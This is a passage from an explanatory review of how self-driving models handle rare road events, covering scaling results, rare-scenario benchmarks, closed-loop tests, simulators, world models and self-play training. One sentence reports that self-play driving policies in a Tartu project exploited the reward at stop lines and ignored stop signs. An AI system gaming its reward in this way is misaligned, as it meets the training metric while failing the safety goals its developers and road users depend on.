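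A smaller path error does not necessarily mean safer driving, and the two studies had different results on safety. Baniodeh and colleagues let their models drive in 30-second simulations and counted a failure when the car collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell steadily as computing power grew, and so did the prediction loss. In Zheng and colleagues' simulator, safety improved quickly at first but more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 recordings, and obedience to traffic rules improved unevenly.

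Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo suggest that earlier studies found little connection between open-loop and closed-loop results because those studies compared models of different designs. That can't explain the result from Zheng and colleagues, who used one design throughout. However, Zheng's team increased only the data, while the Waymo team also enlarged the model. Zheng's team also used a simulator that worked with images, and had only 100 closed-loop scenes, which don't correspond exactly to their open-loop ones. The Waymo result is the stronger of the two, but the Waymo team cautions that its range of computing power is too narrow to establish a law for failures.

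Later work shows that the point of diminishing returns depends on the model and the task. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that imitation in a simplified simulator approached a plateau after about 20,000 scenes, whereas EMMA was still improving at 203,000 hours. In *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026), researchers trained models that generate driving video and predicted the largest model's loss to within 3.6% before training it. They also found that repeated passes over the same data worked about as well as fresh data. Because rare events hardly affect the average loss, predicting it accurately still reveals little about how a model handles them.

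### Rare clips in a large average

Suppose one example in 1,000 shows a rare situation, and the model's loss is 5 on rare examples and 1 on the rest. The average loss is

0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 5 = 1.004.

Suppose rare examples account for 0.5% of a model's average loss. Cutting the loss on ordinary examples by 35% lowers the average by 34.8%, even if the model doesn't improve on rare ones. Halving the loss on rare examples alone lowers it by only 0.25%. A scaling curve can therefore look excellent while the model gets no better at rare cases, and training on the average loss puts little weight on improving them.

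The most direct remedy is to find more rare clips. Zheng and colleagues sorted their recordings into 23 types of scene and added examples of two types on which the planner did badly, while keeping the total at 2 million clips. For the rarer type, merging from a side road onto a fast main road, they went from 643 clips to 2,569, and the path error fell by about a quarter. If this type followed the overall law, the same improvement would have required 4.5 times as much data of every kind, or about 7 million more clips.

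This result explains why companies put so much effort into data mining, or searching recordings for useful clips. Waymo lists identifying the most valuable data as a key challenge. Nvidia's engineers use hand-written rules to find events such as a vehicle cutting in, and balance the number of clips of each type. But a search can only return what a car has recorded and what the rules or the Critic can detect. Merging from a side road is a known category with hundreds of examples, so Zheng and colleagues' success with it doesn't show how to find a situation that nobody has named.

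Reweighting needs no new clips. Engineers multiply the loss on each rare example by a weight, so 600 clips with a weight of ten count as much as 6,000. The rare clips then influence training more but add no variety, so with few clips and a large weight, the model may memorize them. Zheng and colleagues added new clips, so their gains are not evidence that reweighting would work as well.

Reinforcement learning after imitation trains the model in simulation and rewards it for results, such as arriving without a collision, instead of for driving like a person. This addresses compounding errors, because the model practises in situations that its own mistakes lead to. It also discourages reliance on wrong cues, since a car that brakes only when its own brake light is already on soon hits something. But the simulator has to contain the rare event, and the reward has to favour the right response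 to it. A reward for making progress could teach a car to drive round a police car that is holding back traffic.

More training data may also help a planner handle situations that the data doesn't include. Zheng and colleagues removed two types of scene from the training data, one of which was steering round an obstacle on a highway. When trained on 50,000 recordings, the planner did clearly worse on the removed types than on similar scenes it had trained on. The gap nearly closed with 2 million recordings, and the planner did better on the highway scenes than on the familiar ones. It had apparently combined what it learned from driving fast and from steering round obstacles at low speed.

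That is generalization to new combinations, though only in open-loop tests of two types of scene. These combinations were also fairly easy, because the right response to each is a blend of two familiar responses. A road worker holding a stop sign is harder, because blending a car's usual responses to workers and to signs wouldn't produce the right one.

### Knowledge from outside the fleet

A model first trained on broad internet data may already be able to interpret a road worker's sign. This is the main argument against treating fleet data as the limit on what a car can handle. Gao, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *SteerVLA* that rare events often require common sense and knowledge of social norms, which are hard to learn from driving recordings but already present in vision-language models. Waymo makes a similar claim about its own system, whose language model gives "hints" about situations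 far outside the usual training data.

Hwang and colleagues tested the value of this head start on nuScenes. EMMA's average path error was 0.37 metres when training began from random parameters and 0.32 metres when it began from Gemini. Pretraining on Waymo's own driving data lowered it further, to 0.29 metres. Internet knowledge helped, but nuScenes consists mostly of ordinary driving. It is also a weak test of understanding, because a small network that received the car's recent motion but no camera images had an error of 0.35 metres.

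Wagner and colleagues found that in rare scenes, most driving models that write out their reasoning planned better than models that don't, although one did worse than two of the conventional planners. The models also differ in size and training data, so the reasoning may not be the cause. More tellingly, when a model's explanation and its path disagreed, the explanation was usually better, and turning the stated actions into a path with a simple motion formula typically improved the plan. The models evidently had useful knowledge that wasn't reflected in their original paths.

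Some of that knowledge may also disappear when engineers retrain a language model to output paths. Gao and colleagues try to prevent this by splitting the work between two models. One writes instructions such as "decelerate rapidly", a task close to its original one, and the other learns to carry them out. In simulation, this improved driving scores more on rare scenes than overall.

Speed is another obstacle. Waymo considers vision-language models too slow for real-time control and too weak at spatial judgement to drive alone. In *HERMES*, Tang, You and colleagues (2026) use a large model to describe a scene's hazards to a smaller planner. But they prepared the descriptions in advance, so their experiments don't show whether the descriptions would be ready in time on the road.

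Pretraining also changes what counts as an edge case. The internet is full of pictures and accounts of burning cars and flooded roads, so the training data of a model built on Gemini includes them even if no Waymo has ever encountered one. By Chollet's measure, handling them correctly then demonstrates less generalization than it would in a model trained only on driving, though passengers benefit either way. To measure how much pretraining helps, researchers could repeat EMMA's comparison between starting from Gemini and starting from random weights, using rare scenes in a simulation where the model has to drive using what it has learned.

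## Tests of driving models on rare scenarios

A controlled test gives several driving models the same rare scene, so outsiders can compare them directly. Road records don't allow this, because each fleet meets different events and gets different help from maps and remote staff. But test results depend heavily on which scenes the designers choose and how they score the responses.

### Choosing the scenes

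Designers can select scenes by rarity, as Waymo did for its end-to-end driving dataset (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *WOD-E2E*). In a trial on 6.39 million miles of recorded driving, an automated search picked out 6,888 miles, or 0.1%, for reasons such as an animal on the road or a construction zone that changed the route. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those miles, or 0.03% of the total. The published dataset has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, in 11 categories.

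Scenes that make up 0.03% of miles driven are rare for one driver, but at 4 million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would drive about 1,300 miles of them. Many of these scenes are therefore probably not edge cases for Waymo's own software, though they may well be for a university's model.

In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted an unusual sight only if it made the car do something like brake, yield, stop or change lanes, so a horse standing in a field wouldn't qualify. They cut recordings from Motional's cars into 30-second clips, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used the front-camera footage to rate the difficulty of each clip from 1 to 10. Experts checked the clips rated 5 or higher and confirmed 81.72% of them. The final dataset has 20,000 clips of 20 seconds.

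This rule excludes scenes that are merely unusual, but it relies on the recorded car having reacted. If a car drove past a closure sign without slowing, as Waymo's did in Phoenix, the clip could be excluded even though the car should have taken a different route. The 81.72% figure also doesn't measure how many rare scenes Gemini missed, because the experts never saw the clips Gemini rated below 5.

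Designers can also choose scenarios for their danger, usually by altering a recorded scene so that another vehicle threatens the car. A dangerous scene can still be a familiar one, such as a stationary car in the lane ahead.

### How a crash can outscore a safe manoeuvre

Open-loop tests often score a plan by its average distance from the recorded driver's path. Suppose a large box lies in the middle of the lane, with free space on both sides, and the recorded driver passed it 2 metres to the left. A plan that passes 2 metres to the right is just as safe, but at the box it is 4 metres from the recorded path. A plan that drives straight into the box is only 2 metres away, so it gets a better score. Stopping gets the worst score. At 10 metres per second, a car that brakes at 4 metres per second squared stops after 12.5 metres. If the recorded driver kept a steady speed, the stopped car is 37.5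 metres behind after five seconds.

Waymo's dataset replaces the single recorded path with three that trained raters have scored from 0 to 10. A plan that stays close enough to a rated path gets that path's score. Outside that tolerance, the score drops quickly, to a minimum of 4. If the raters had included a pass on the right, the plan in the example would do well. But the comparison uses only the positions at three and five seconds, so a plan that clips the box in between could still score highly.

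The two measures often rank real models differently. Among 19 entries to Waymo's public challenge, WayNet had one of the smallest distance errors but a much lower rater score than most. Poutine had the highest rater score of the entries with detailed reports, at 7.99. Its developers had used the rater score as a reward in training, which may account for part of its lead. AutoVLA, which writes out its reasoning before it plans, scored 7.56, practically the same as a small network without a language model (7.54).

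### KITScenes LongTail

Wagner and colleagues built the KITScenes LongTail dataset of rare scenes from two years of driving in and around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest. It has 1,000 nine-second scenarios, 400 of them for testing. The scenarios include road closures, accidents, roadworks, snow, heavy rain and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. Night driving also counts as rare, because about 88% of the nuScenes dataset takes place by day. Each scenario comes with an instruction such as "overtake truck driving on the right", and in some the car can't safely obey it.

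A model receives camera images and the car's recent path, and plans the next five seconds. The multi-manoeuvre score compares this plan with three reference paths for the scenario, which come from five categories:

| The plan most resembles | Score |
|---|---|
| The expert's path | 10 |
| The expert's path at the wrong speed | 7 |
| A reasonable path that ignores the instruction | 4 |
| Leaving the road without a crash | 1 |
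| A crash | 0 |

For the top three categories, the score falls with distance from the reference, and jerky or winding plans lose up to two points. A plan that resembles none of the references gets 3.5 before any deduction, and one that doesn't fit the car's current motion gets 0. So in the example with the box, passing on the right would get a low score unless somebody had drawn that path in advance.

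Wagner and colleagues checked the measure against closed-loop results in a simulator. Its correlation with those results was 0.59, compared with −0.45 for distance error (negative because a larger error means worse driving). Based on the squared correlations, the measure accounts for about 35% of the variation in closed-loop results, and distance error for about 20%.

The models in the next table were tested "zero-shot", without any training on the dataset. UniAD and DMAD are conventional end-to-end planners, and Epona is a world model, a network trained to predict how a scene will develop. The other four produce written reasoning.

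| Model | Written reasoning | Mean score | Mean distance error (m) | Median distance error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | No | 3.29 | 10.90 | 6.79 |
| DMAD | No | 3.52 | 10.04 | 5.51 |
| Epona | No | 2.74 | 17.67 | 12.57 |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 3.13 | 22.12 | 7.92 |
| OneVL | Yes | 3.91 | 3.70 | 2.72 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Yes | 4.69 | 3.30 | 2.67 |
| Alpamayo 2 | Yes | 5.06 | 2.51 | 1.91 |

None of these results is good. Even Alpamayo 2 has a median score of 3.5, the value for a plan that matches no reference. Median distance ranks the models in the same order as the score, so distance can still separate models that perform very differently. It is less reliable for comparing models that perform similarly and for judging a single manoeuvre.

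Wagner and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning models generalize better holds for only three of the four. The exception, AutoVLA, scored below both UniAD and DMAD and had the largest mean distance error of all the models. A minority of very bad plans inflates that mean, but AutoVLA's median error is also higher than UniAD's and DMAD's.

Without the written reasoning, the scores of AutoVLA and both Alpamayo models rose slightly, and OneVL's fell slightly. The reasoning therefore contributes little during planning. It may still help during training, because Huang and colleagues found that training a model on reasoning improved its planning even when the model produced none during the test.

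### Stated actions and planned paths

In the same scenes, models often don't follow their own reasoning. In one example, a model writes that the right side of its lane is closed ahead, so it will slow down and steer slightly left. But the path it then plans goes straight at the same speed.

Wagner and colleagues counted such cases by using a small language model to classify the steering and acceleration each driving model stated for the first three seconds and for the last two. All four stated actions matched the planned path in 39% of scenes for OneVL, 29% for AutoVLA and 16% for Alpamayo 1.5. The classifier could produce false mismatches by misreading the text, but it handled paraphrases well in a separate check.

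When AutoVLA's stated actions disagreed with its path, the stated actions scored better 86% of the time. Converting them into paths with a simple motion formula raised its mean score from 3.13 to 3.90, above UniAD and DMAD. However, better reasoning may not account for the whole gain, because the researchers had tuned the formula on 500 other scenarios from the same dataset, an advantage the zero-shot models lacked.

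The Alpamayo models, the best planners in the test, were exceptions. When their stated actions and plans disagreed, the stated action was better only 46% and 38% of the time, and following it lowered both models' scores by almost 0.4.

### Aggressive traffic

The tests described so far use scenes much as a car recorded them. *Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) started from ordinary nuScenes scenes and gave one nearby vehicle a new, aggressive path, such as a sudden cut-in. A video generator then produced matching camera images. The table shows the share of planned paths that would hit something, averaged over one, two and three seconds ahead.

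| Planner | Original scenes | Original scenes, regenerated as video | Aggressive scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.29% | 0.32% | 3.95% |
| VAD | 0.26% | 0.37% | 7.05% |
| SparseDrive | 0.11% | 0.16% | 1.03% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.10% | 0.16% | 1.67% |

Later work cites this as collision rates up to 26 times higher. That figure applies only to VAD, whose rate rose *by* 26 times its original level, to 27 times that level. The regenerated scenes are a fairer baseline because they also contain the video generator's flaws. Against that baseline, VAD's collision rate was 19 times as high and SparseDrive's was about 7 times as high.

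One failure looks like a clear case of poor generalization. When a car overtook on the right, UniAD predicted that the car would turn right, and UniAD didn't give way. The researchers suspect that cars in the right-hand lane usually turned right in the training data.

Challenger is an open-loop test. It keeps only scenes in which the recorded car gets through safely without reacting to the aggressive vehicle, so a planner that reproduced the recorded path without detecting that vehicle would get a perfect score.

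In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) retrained DiffusionDrive on Challenger-type scenes. Its collision rate on Challenger fell from 1.67% to 0.63%, and its distance error roughly halved. In a closed-loop test, however, it crashed in 38.8% of runs, compared with 37.5% before retraining, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

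### Letting the model drive

Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) modelled that closed-loop test, NeuroNCAP, on European crash-avoidance tests. Software first learns a 3D model of a street from a recorded drive. It then produces camera images for the car's current position, the planner under test proposes a path, and a vehicle model moves the car along it. The cycle repeats with new images from the car's new position.

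Ljungbergh and colleagues tested the driving models UniAD and VAD in scenarios where the car will hit another vehicle after about four seconds unless it brakes or steers. The other vehicle is stationary in the lane, approaching head-on or crossing from the side. A run without a collision earns 5 points, and a crash earns up to 4, depending on how much the car reduced the impact speed. Both models failed badly, although they perceived their surroundings accurately.

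Seyam and colleagues obtained SparseDrive's often-quoted collision rate of 28.0% by running the published model themselves; the figure isn't from the SparseDrive paper. It is the share of complete runs that end in a crash, whereas the planner's rate of about 1% on Challenger is the share of short plans that overlap an object. SparseDrive scored 4.9 out of 5 with stationary vehicles, but only 3.7 in head-on scenarios and 3.4 in side ones.

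Scores from different papers may not be directly comparable. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) reports a head-on score of 2.38 as the state of the art, well below the score Seyam and colleagues measured for SparseDrive, a 2024 model. Either that earlier paper left SparseDrive out of its comparison or the two papers used different set-ups.

Seyam and colleagues also found that SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive had each detected the other vehicle before about 96% of their crashes. This resembles Waymo's flood and school-bus failures, in which the software detected what mattered but responded badly. However, the obstacles in NeuroNCAP are ordinary vehicles, so the result doesn't show that the planners would detect a strange object equally well. The test also doesn't include pedestrians, because its image software can handle only rigid objects.

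*Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tested UniAD and VAD on a second closed-loop platform, using more than 500 altered recordings from another Waymo dataset, with cut-ins, sudden braking and conflicts at junctions. The results were similar, with both models doing markedly worse than in normal traffic. In one scene UniAD began to swerve but still crashed.

Bench2Drive covers a wider range of situations, but its images are computer-drawn. It has 220 scenarios in the CARLA simulator. Its driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by penalties for collisions and traffic offences. Gao and colleagues selected 80 routes from 11 categories they considered rare. Their model SteerVLA scored 91.91 on these routes, compared with 83.87 for SimLingo, the strongest earlier model.

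Three categories (construction zones, traffic accidents and blocked intersections) account for about 98% of that advantage but only 25 of the 80 routes. In construction zones, the score rose from 62.7 to 96.5. With jaywalking pedestrians, SteerVLA did slightly worse than SimLingo.

SteerVLA also scored a little higher on the rare routes than on the whole benchmark, where it got 90.71. The rare routes were evidently no harder for it than the rest, perhaps because its training drives came from the same simulator. SteerVLA takes 2.51 seconds to reach a decision, and the simulation didn't penalize this delay. A car at 30 mph would travel about 34 metres in that time.

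### From test scenes to the road

Most of the planners tested are research models that use only cameras, and none is the complete software of a working robotaxi. Waymo supplied scenes and a simplified baseline model. A robotaxi may also have lidar, an HD map, a separate safety check and remote assistance, so its failure rate on the same scenes could be far lower. The 28% for SparseDrive is therefore not an estimate of how often a Waymo would crash.

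The scenes are also too short to test for some of the failures that matter most on the road. A nine-second scenario can't show whether a car remembers a "road closed" sign from a quarter of a mile back, or stays stopped until a school bus pulls in its stop arm. A plan for the next five seconds reveals little about whether the car would request help.

The designers' judgement of what is rare also limits the results. Waymo's categories and Gemini's difficulty ratings can only reflect what people or models already consider unusual. A scene that is rare on the road may still be common in a particular model's training data, which outsiders often can't inspect.

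Publishing rare cases makes this problem worse because they soon become training material. Waymo released 2,037 of its segments for training, and nuReasoning provides 17,000 clips. Both keep some test data or answers private, which protects those scenes, but models can still train on others of the same kind. A model that has trained on thousands of published roadworks and then handles a private one has mainly shown local generalization. A stronger test would leave whole categories out of training, as Zheng and colleagues did with two types of scene, but it works only if the developers know and disclose all of the model's training data.

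## Simulating rare events for training and testing

A simulator can present a driving model with a rare scene a thousand times, with small changes each time, without putting anyone at risk. Waymo reports that its software drives billions of miles in virtual worlds, several times the distance its cars have covered without a driver. The usefulness of those miles depends on how the simulator produces the road, the traffic and the sensor data.

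### Replayed, reactive and reconstructed scenes

The simplest simulators replay a log of a recorded drive, so other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car under test does. If new software brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the vehicle behind may hit the test car, although a real driver would have slowed down. A replay is therefore reliable only until the test car's behaviour departs from the recording.

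In other simulators, the traffic reacts. The vehicles may follow a simple formula, such as one that sets each vehicle's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead, or a model trained on human driving. O'Kelly and colleagues trained their model on recordings of US highway traffic. One network drove the simulated vehicles, while a second learned to distinguish its driving from the recordings. The first earned a reward whenever the second classified its driving as real. They trained several such drivers to represent a range of human styles. They also note that the recordings contain no automated cars, so they can't show how people behave around one.

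Driving models that work from camera images also need realistic pictures, which engineers can get by reconstructing a recorded street in 3D. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains how Nvidia's simulator AlpaSim does this. Software uses the camera video, the car's positions, the tracks of other objects and a map to build the scene from many small, soft-edged blobs of colour, a technique called 3D Gaussian splatting. A separate model of the road surface lets the simulator check for collisions and for wheels off the road. The simulator redraws the camera images each time the car moves, as in NeuroNCAP.

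The reconstruction gets worse as the car under test moves away from the recorded path, because it contains only what the cameras recorded. If the recorded car stayed behind a lorry, for example, the recording lacks the front of the lorry and whatever the lorry hid. When the car under test overtakes, the simulator has to draw surfaces it has no data for, and the picture breaks up. This is a serious limitation for rare events, which often require a swerve or detour that the recorded driver never made.

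### Generative world models

A generative world model is a learned simulator that produces future sensor data in response to the car's actions. It can fill in surfaces that no camera recorded, because it has learned from many other videos what streets usually look like.

The model in *M4World* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) receives the positions of the car's sensors, the car's path, an overhead map, and a text description of the weather and time of day. For each object, it also receives a 3D box, a category, a picture and a written description.

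The model works on a compressed form of video. It generates each short stretch by starting from random noise and removing it in four steps, guided by the inputs and the video so far. A decoder turns the result into matching camera images and a lidar scan. Because each stretch depends on earlier ones, errors can build up as they do in imitation learning, so Cheng and colleagues also trained the model on its own output, in sequences of 600 frames. It can now keep a scene stable for a minute. However, with six cameras and one lidar at medium resolution, it generates only 2.3 frames a second on eight data-centre processors, while the real sensors record ten.

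The Waymo World Model, which the company introduced in February 2026, builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive 3D environments. Waymo trained it further so that it produces lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can control it in three ways:

- By action. They give the car a different route or manoeuvre from the recorded one, for instance to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding.
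- By layout. They add or move road users, redraw the road or change the traffic signals.
- By text. They change the weather or the time of day, or request a whole scene, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo would have recorded at the same spot.

Wayve designed its GAIA models (GAIA-1 in 2023, GAIA-2 in 2025) for driving. Engineers control them by specifying the scene layout, the weather, other road users and the car's own path. Nvidia's Cosmos is closer to Genie 3 because it is a general model of the physical world that developers adapt to driving. Nvidia did this to produce synthetic training data. Waymo favors the general approach, arguing that a model trained only on a company's own road data learns from limited experience. That is plausible for tornadoes and elephants, but Waymo's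 announcement contains no measurements, so it doesn't show that the general approach works better.

### Making crashes common and correcting for it

Realistic simulated traffic is nearly as uneventful as real traffic. Importance sampling gets around this by making dangerous events more common in the simulator and then giving each one less weight:

P(crash) ≈ (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ).

Here n is the number of runs, and I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. The events in run i have probability p(xᵢ) in normal traffic and q(xᵢ) in the altered traffic.

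Suppose the vehicle ahead brakes violently in 1 run in 10,000, and the car under test crashes in a tenth of those runs and in no others. The true crash rate is then 1 in 100,000. Estimating it with a standard error of 10% takes about 100 crashes, or 10 million runs. If the vehicle ahead instead brakes violently in half of all runs, about 2,000 runs produce 1,000 violent stops and 100 crashes, which is 99.98% fewer runs for the same number of crashes. Each crash gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002 to correct for the more frequent braking, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 2,000, which is again 1 in 100,000.

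The correction relies on p being right. If drivers brake violently in 1 run in 1,000 rather than the assumed 1 in 10,000, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate, and more runs won't reveal the error. The altered traffic must also include every event that could cause a crash. If it contains no wrong-way drivers, the estimate leaves out crashes involving them.

Choosing how to alter the traffic is hard when a scene has many vehicles. O'Kelly and colleagues repeatedly ran batches of simulations, picked out the most dangerous runs and adjusted the traffic to resemble them more closely. This produced 2 to 20 times as many rare events as ordinary sampling.

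Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, achieved much larger gains. In their simulator, nearly all vehicles drive like recorded human drivers. A network sets only the probability that the most threatening vehicle makes a hostile move, such as cutting in. Its reward increases with the precision of the resulting crash estimate. To overcome the curse of rarity, Feng and colleagues deleted every moment without danger from the network's training data, which removed 99.78% of the time steps on a two-lane highway.

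The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate a crash rate to within about 30%.

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Altered traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
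| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 179,000 times |

On the tracks, a real car drove while receiving sensor data that represented virtual vehicles around it. Those two speed-ups depend on a calculated figure because nobody drove 25 million ordinary tests there.

Feng and colleagues call their method unbiased, meaning that its average result equals that of ordinary simulated traffic. They checked this on the two-lane highway, where ordinary traffic produced about 37 crashes in 234 million tests and the altered traffic produced about 10,000 in 3.15 million. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed, although 37 crashes are only enough to estimate a rate to within about 25% either way. This check does not compare the simulator with a real road. The simulator varies only vehicle movements and road shape, so it can't be used to estimate how often a car would misread a flooded lane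 or a police officer's signal.

### Self-play

In self-play, many copies of one driving policy share simulated roads and learn by trial and error from encounters with each other. They drive very badly at first, so they get plenty of practice with dangerous situations that are missing from recordings of competent drivers.

The best-known example is Gigaflow (Cusumano-Towner et al., 2025), which learned without any human driving data. According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), training took ten days and covered 1.6 billion km (about a billion miles). That is more than three times Waymo's driverless total.

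Driving a long distance in simulation isn't enough to make a planner versatile. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* reports planners that trained with copies of themselves for 100 billion steps and still didn't adapt fully when vehicles controlled by formulas replaced those copies. Gigaflow avoided this by varying the rewards during training, so that its copies drove in many different ways.

Training on a wider variety of roads also reduces collisions, up to a point. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained on 10 maps caused a collision in 42.8% of tests with formula-driven traffic. The rate fell to 28.9% with 100 maps, 5.8% with 1,000 and 3.2% with 10,000, but 50,000 maps brought no further gain (3.8%). With 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving data cut the rate from 28.9% to 16.8%, while adding three hours cut it only to 21.8%.

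A team building on Gigaflow's ideas, with the aim of deploying a self-play policy in Tartu, Estonia, did not match Gigaflow's performance. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) lists the likely reasons. The policies exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, ignored stop signs and relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate. But they negotiated junctions without collisions in specially built scenarios, and almost always turned from the correct lane.

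A driving policy trained by self-play can rely on copies of itself to cooperate because they have learned the same habits, but a person may not give way when a copy would. *SPACeR* (2025) describes this difference from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. Self-play also can't teach conventions that the simulator leaves out, such as staying behind the police in a traffic break.

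### Measured effects on rare cases

Liu and colleagues tested whether synthetic camera views can replace real ones in training. Many rare events are recorded only on dashcam videos, which show a single view, but the driving model Alpamayo-R1 needs several. Their software, OpenLongTail, estimates how the camera moved and generates the missing views. They then trained Alpamayo-R1 further on different mixtures of training data and tested it in the simulator AlpaSim, in scenes with cyclists, roadworks, uncommon vehicles and junctions with unusual layouts.

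| Additional training data | Average score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 ordinary clips | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| Ordinary clips and Nvidia's rare clips, real views | 0.764 | 0% |
| Ordinary clips and Nvidia's rare clips, synthetic side views | 0.748 | 0% |
| The same with Waymo's rare clips added, real views | 0.736 | 5.6% |
| The same with Waymo's rare clips added, synthetic side views | 0.748 | 5.6% |

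Most of the improvement came from the ordinary clips, perhaps because they helped the model adjust to the test's camera set-up. The rare clips removed the few remaining collisions. Liu and colleagues mention 53 test events, but the rates and averages in their results fit a set of 18: eight junctions, six uncommon vehicles, two cyclists and two roadworks. If the set had 18 events, the drop from 11.1% to zero is a difference of two events.

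Adding Waymo's clips brought back one kind of failure at the complex junctions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the content of the clips, since Nvidia's data had 62 examples of people directing traffic and Waymo's had none. Adding more rare data can therefore dilute the rare examples a model needs.

The synthetic side views worked about as well as real ones, which is useful because dashcam videos are plentiful. But every clip had a real front view and showed a real rare event, so the experiment didn't test whether a model would learn as much from invented events.

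Cheng and colleagues went further and generated the rare object itself, a truck hauling large trees whose branches hide almost the whole truck from behind. Such trucks appeared in fewer than five clips in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving. They adapted M4World to those clips and used it to generate 500 ten-second videos. A detection network trained on 50,000 real clips found 1.0% of the tree-hauling trucks in a test set. When the 500 synthetic clips were added to the training data, it found 69.7%, and its accuracy on ordinary objects stayed nearly the same (66.7% and 66.8%).

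The gain is striking, but the test set had only 99 labelled boxes, probably from a handful of trucks. Cheng and colleagues also didn't report how well the detector does when trained repeatedly on the few real clips alone, so it is unclear how much the generated variety added. The test measured only detection, and a car can detect something and still respond badly, as in the flood and school-bus failures.

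Seyam and colleagues trained two planners to respond to dangerous driving by another vehicle. For each planner, they first searched for attacks, meaning ways the other vehicle could cause a crash. Rendering one scene as video takes 1.4 hours on a graphics processor, so they ran the search without video, giving the planner's decision-making component the true positions of vehicles instead of images. They then used a geometric solver to look for an escape from each attack and discarded the 15% of attacks that had none. They rendered 50 scenes per planner and trained the planner to take the escapes. The table gives the collision rates on the closed-loop test NeuroNCAP. Except in the first row, each figure is an average over three training runs with 50 scenes.

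| Scenes used for further training | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recovery after drifting off the path | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted stationary and oncoming vehicles | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Challenger-style attacks, aimed at no planner | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Attacks aimed at the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Attacks aimed at this planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

Training on fifty well-chosen scenes roughly halved collisions, with little effect on ordinary driving. The improvement held in a test that renders images with a different kind of software than the training scenes used, but how broadly it applies is less certain. SparseDrive got most of the benefit even when trained on attacks aimed at DiffusionDrive. DiffusionDrive got only about a third of the benefit from attacks aimed at SparseDrive, so it had largely learned to handle its own weaknesses. Every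 scene had a single hostile vehicle and no threatened pedestrians or cyclists, and head-on threats remained the hardest to handle.

### Failures that nobody asks for

One objection is that a simulator produces only what its makers think to request and what its training videos contain. Engineers can't request an elephant, for example, unless they think of one. M4World's truck supports this objection, because the team had to identify the problem before supplying real clips of it. Cheng and colleagues found that training on general driving data didn't guarantee reliable control over rare objects.

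Automated search weakens the objection somewhat. Seyam and colleagues' search found six types of attack, including cut-ins and sudden braking, although they had specified none. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues rewarded a network for causing crashes, and three vehicles boxed in the car under test. Such searches find dangerous arrangements that nobody had in mind. But they can only rearrange what is already in the simulator, so a search over vehicle movements will never produce a road worker who turns a sign round.

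Training on a broad range of videos gives Genie 3 material for simulating many things that no Waymo has encountered. Engineers could have a language model write thousands of unusual prompts for it, so the range of scenes would no longer depend on one team's imagination.

Scoring is harder because someone has to define what counts as a failure. The searches described here count collisions, so they miss a car that drives between cones into an empty closed lane or overtakes police during a traffic break without hitting anything. To penalize these mistakes, engineers need a rule that identifies them, and a team that could write the rule would already understand much of the problem. Simulation is therefore better suited to finding unforeseen collisions than unforeseen social rules.

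Being able to simulate a rare event does not ensure that a car will handle it safely. In February 2026 Waymo showed a simulation of a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it, and in May it recalled its cars because they might drive into deep water on faster roads. It is unknown why Waymo's ability to simulate floods did not prevent this problem. Waymo may not have run the recalled software through simulated floods, or may have simulated only slow streets like the cul-de-sac. The simulated water may have looked different to the sensors from real water, or the scoring may have accepted cars that slowed down instead of stopping. Or the simulator may have revealed the fault without leaving enough time to fix it.

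### Physical errors and unrealistic road users

Generated scenes can look right but be physically wrong. Cheng and colleagues found that a standard technique for making videos match their instructions more closely shifted the distances in the lidar scans, so they replaced it. When they checked the results with a vision-language model, it classified 59.1% of generated objects as matching their written descriptions, compared with 75.4% of objects in real video, and 84.5% as looking like the same object from different cameras, compared with 93.3% in real video.

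Such flaws could teach a model the wrong cue. If hostile vehicles appear only in synthetic clips, a planner may learn to brake for the slight blur the generator leaves on them. It would then do well in simulation but fail to brake for a hostile vehicle on the road.

A video model may also leave out forces that act on the car. M4World takes the car's path as an input, so it can show the car driving through water that would really stop it or make it float. A simulator needs the water's depth and a separate calculation of grip and buoyancy to model this correctly.

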